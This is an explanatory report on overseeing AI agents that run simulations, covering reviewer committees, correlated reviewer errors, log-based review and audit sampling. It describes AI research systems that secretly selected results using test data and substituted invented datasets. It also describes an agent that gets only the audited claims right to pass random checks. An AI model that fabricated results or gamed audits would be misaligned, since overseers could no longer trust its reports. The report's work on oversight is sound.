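Dong measured the same limit for checks on reported numbers. He planted 74 faults in small scientific reports. In 49, the report, the results file and the run log disagreed somewhere. In the other 25, all three contained the same false number. A fixed script that traced each number to its source caught all 49 inconsistencies and none of the 25 consistent fabrications. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out the answer from the program by hand, although two of those flags rested on wrong calculations. Rerunning the programs missed four faults because the correct outputs were so close to zero that the planted changes fell within the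 permitted difference.

Fabricated results that agree with the logs may be less common than those that contradict them. *VeriLoop* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that 85.9 percent of fabricated results contradict existing logs. It also describes a system that runs its free checks before it pays for any model to review the work. These checks confirm, for example, that a number appears in the log file it cites and has the same sign there. This order makes sense for most overseers, as long as they follow it with another kind of check for the roughly one in seven fabrications that agree with the logs.

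### What a committee of reviewing models adds

Park and colleagues tested reviewers on three molecular dynamics tasks. An agent running on GPT-5-mini wrote each simulation script with access to the simulator's manual. The researchers first added an annotator, a GPT-5 model that pointed out the relevant passages in the manual, and then a committee of two GPT-5 reviewers that read each script before the simulation started. If either reviewer found a definite error, the agent had to revise the script.

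On a heat conduction task, the annotator raised the share of correct scripts from 42 to 72 percent, and the committee raised it to 95 percent. On the hardest task, depositing copper on a surface, the annotator raised the share from zero to 19 percent, and the committee raised it to 34 percent. On the third task, the movement of lithium ions, the annotator alone raised it from 1 to 66 percent, and Park and colleagues report a further gain from the committee.

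Human experts also graded a small sample of scripts and found fewer silent errors with each component the researchers added. In the heat task, every silent error in the sample came from leaving out one option that the calculation needs. The committee found the omission by comparing the script with the manual.

The committee had a similar effect on the battery electrolyte workflow, which the researchers ran hundreds of times with precomputed simulation output. Some runs reached the last stage and reported a wrong value that a user could easily believe because it was within a factor of two of the right one. The committee cut the share of such runs from 17.8 to 7.5 percent.

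These reviewers had a manual to compare the script with and used a more capable model than the agent's. The study doesn't show that a reviewer only as capable as the agent would do as well.

Reviewer models also raise false alarms. Taverniers and colleagues gave one 12 valid input files and 12 copies with a planted contradiction. It found all 12 contradictions but approved only one of the valid files, so the team left the reviewer out of their main system. In Dong's study, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 69 percent of correct programs when its instructions described the whole research problem. When the instructions named the one step the program was supposed to carry out, that fell to 36 percent, but the share of defective programs it caught also fell, from 88 to 73 percent.

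Suppose 100 of 1,000 setups are wrong, and the reviewer flags 73 percent of the wrong ones and 36 percent of the right ones. It will flag 73 wrong setups and 324 right ones, so only 18 percent of its flags will be justified. Of the 603 setups it approves, 27 will be wrong. That is an error rate of 4.5 percent, down from 10 percent before the review, but somebody still has to look at the 397 flagged setups.

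Some apparent false alarms are justified. The reviewer raised 12 flags on reports that Dong had meant to be free of faults, and eight of those flags pointed to real defects in how he had built the reports.

### Three reviewers can count as little more than one

A second reviewer adds less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as an effective number of reviewers:

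effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Five small open models, each used with two styles of prompt, served as ten reviewers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent reviewers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4.

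Suppose two reviewers each miss 8 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.64 percent of errors will get past both reviewers. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, this rises to about 4.8 percent, so the second reviewer catches only about 40 percent of what the first one missed.

Hossain and colleagues had the models choose the better of two answers, so the exact correlations may not hold for simulations. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

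Zhou, Qian and Leung saw this in simulation analysis too. In one task, five of the six models averaged daily river flows over each month before looking for extremes, which smooths out short floods, so any of the five would probably have approved the others' work.

A different kind of checker is therefore usually worth more than a third model. Adding weaker models for variety can lower accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined five open models with six leading ones, the effective number of reviewers doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. An overseer can measure how much reviewers' blind spots overlap by giving them all the same setups with known errors and counting the errors they all miss.

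### Reviewing logs and code instead of the report

What a reviewer can see also matters. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two AI systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that do machine-learning research and write papers about it.

Both systems selected results in a way that readers could not detect from their papers. In machine learning, researchers set aside test data for a single final measurement and shouldn't use it to choose between methods. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished projects to choose from, then swapped the test scores so that the project with the best training results had the worst test score. After the swap, the AI Scientist v2 chose the project with the worst training results in 49 percent of trials, up from none.

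The systems also sometimes replaced the data they were given with a smaller or invented dataset, without always saying so in the paper. Two runs reported 100 percent accuracy on a task where wrong labels should have limited it to about 80 percent.

The researchers then tested whether a reviewing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of problem. For each kind, they used 200 projects, half of which had that problem.

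| Problem | Detected from the paper | False alarms | Detected with logs and code | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy test problems | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Training on the test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misusing measures of success | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting results afterwards | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

The reviewer was right 51 percent of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 percent of the time when it also had the logs and code. Even then it missed a third of the selected results, and some of the problems may have been unusually easy to find because the researchers had planted them. Both the systems and the reviewer are from 2025, so the rates are out of date. The advantage of logs should last longer, because even a perfect reader can't find discarded runs in a paper that omits them.

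Human reviewers also benefit from seeing the material behind a report. For *FARS* (2026), reviewers compared the claims in AI-written papers with the code, logs and raw outputs. They mentioned fabricated results 21 times and treated 16 of these as breaches of research integrity. *FARS* concludes that a review of the text alone would miss such errors. For a simulation, the reviewer should get the specification, run register and raw output along with the report.

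### Matching the effort to the stakes

Engineers and medical regulators already adjust their checks to the risk. Under ASME V&V 40, a standard first published in 2018 for simulations of medical devices, the risk depends on how much the simulation influences the decision compared with other evidence, and on how much harm a wrong decision could do.

The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) sets out a risk-based approach for companies that submit simulations to the agency. It recommends how to use V&V 40 and doesn't cover standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. The same reasoning should apply when an AI agent sets up a physics simulation, because the agent's involvement doesn't change the kind of model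 being assessed.

NASA has followed a similar principle for years. In a presentation on its original standard, NASA (2010) advised that whether the standard covers a model should depend on the risk of the model's intended use. NASA approved the current version, NASA-STD-7009B, in March 2024. NASA (2025) revised the accompanying handbook to add guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

For an agent's conclusion, the two factors could translate into checks like these:

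| | Other evidence also supports the decision | The decision rests mainly on the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake is cheap to reverse | Fixed checks | Fixed checks and a second model with access to the logs |
| A mistake is costly or dangerous | Also an expert review of the specification and assumptions | Also a new setup by someone else, and measurements where possible |

The same result can need different amounts of checking, depending on how it is used. If a city uses the simulated 9 percent rise in wind speed to decide where to put a bench, fixed checks are enough. If it approves the tower on that figure alone, someone should rebuild the simulation or test a scale model in a wind tunnel.

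For ordinary financial decisions, a rough calculation can help show whether a review is worth paying for. Suppose 10 percent of an agent's conclusions are wrong, and a $200 review catches 70 percent of the errors. If acting on a wrong conclusion costs $50,000, the review saves an average of 0.1 × 0.7 × $50,000 = $3,500. If the mistake costs only $1,000, the review saves an average of $70 and isn't worth it. The calculation leaves out the cost of false alarms, and it is a poor guide where an error could injure someone.

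### How many claims to check

When there are too many claims to check, the overseer can check a random sample. If a share p of the claims is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen claims include at least one wrong one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 10 percent wrong and 29 claims checked, this is 1 − 0.9²⁹, or 95 percent.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Claims to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
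|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers are for a long list of claims. In a report with 40 claims, four of them wrong, checking 21 is enough. The formula also assumes that the checker recognizes every error in the claims it checks. If 10 percent of the claims are wrong and the checker recognizes only half of the errors, it needs to check 59 claims instead of 29.

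Finding no errors in a sample of 29 claims rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only error rates above about 10 percent, so a report with 300 claims could still contain nearly 30 wrong ones. The sample also has less than a 10 percent chance of including any particular claim in that report. The overseer should therefore check every claim that the decision depends on and use the sample for the rest.

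The claims should come from different runs where possible. If all 29 come from a single run with the wrong inflow, tracing each one to the output won't reveal the error.

When the sample contains an error, the overseer should find its cause and check every other claim that cause could have affected. In the wind example, the agent averaged the two runs over different periods, so any other comparison between those runs would need recalculating.

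### An agent that can anticipate the check

Random sampling works only if the agent can't tell which claims the overseer will check. Suppose the agent knows which 29 of its 300 claims are in the sample and takes enough care to get those right. If 10 percent of the others are wrong, the report contains about 27 errors and the overseer finds none of them.

This can happen without any intention to deceive. If developers repeatedly adjust an agent using the results of the same checks, it may get better at passing them without getting more accurate elsewhere. The overseer should therefore wait until the agent has submitted its final report and files, save a copy that the agent can't change, and only then draw the sample. Every claim should have some chance of being selected, including those that are tedious to check. The agent may know that audits take place, as long as it can't predict what they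 will cover.

The program that keeps the run register should also produce the logs. A reviewer who checks the report against the agent's own log is comparing two statements from the same source. Luo and colleagues warn that their method may fail when misconduct never appears in the logs.

### Will better models make outside checks unnecessary?

There is good evidence that better models make fewer errors. When Park and colleagues switched every model in the copper task to GPT-5.4, the share of correct scripts rose from 34 to 64 percent. The experts graded five of these scripts and found no silent errors, though two contained errors that would have stopped the simulation. In the Earth system study, the three strongest models got all 84 runs right with the validated tools after one repair. Current models are several generations newer than these, so they probably do better still.

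But users also give better models longer tasks, and errors accumulate over the steps. If each step is 98 percent reliable, a five-step task succeeds 90 percent of the time and a 50-step task only 36 percent. Park and colleagues expect outside structure to remain necessary for this reason. Their argument is weaker for an agent that notices and fixes its early mistakes.

Greater ability can also make the remaining errors harder to see. When the models in the Earth system study repaired their own code, 39 crashes turned into silent failures, 26 of them in the work of the three strongest models. A better model also can't know which type of steel the user has in mind if the user hasn't said, although it may be more likely to ask.

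An overseer also needs a way to tell whether a model has improved, which gets harder as errors become rarer. As the table of sample sizes shows, a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error requires about 29 checks when 10 percent of claims are wrong and about 299 when 1 percent are.

Better models can make outside checks less work to build by helping to write them. Taverniers and colleagues used Claude Code and Codex to develop their fixed routines and the tests for them. They then tried the physics checks on 15 deliberate violations and one valid case, and the checks flagged every violation and passed the valid case.

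An overseer can audit a random sample of every agent's work and use the results to decide how much checking to drop. If the error rate for one kind of task stays low, the overseer can routinely review that kind of task less often. Reviews should return to their original frequency when the model, the simulator or the type of question changes, because the old error rate may no longer apply.
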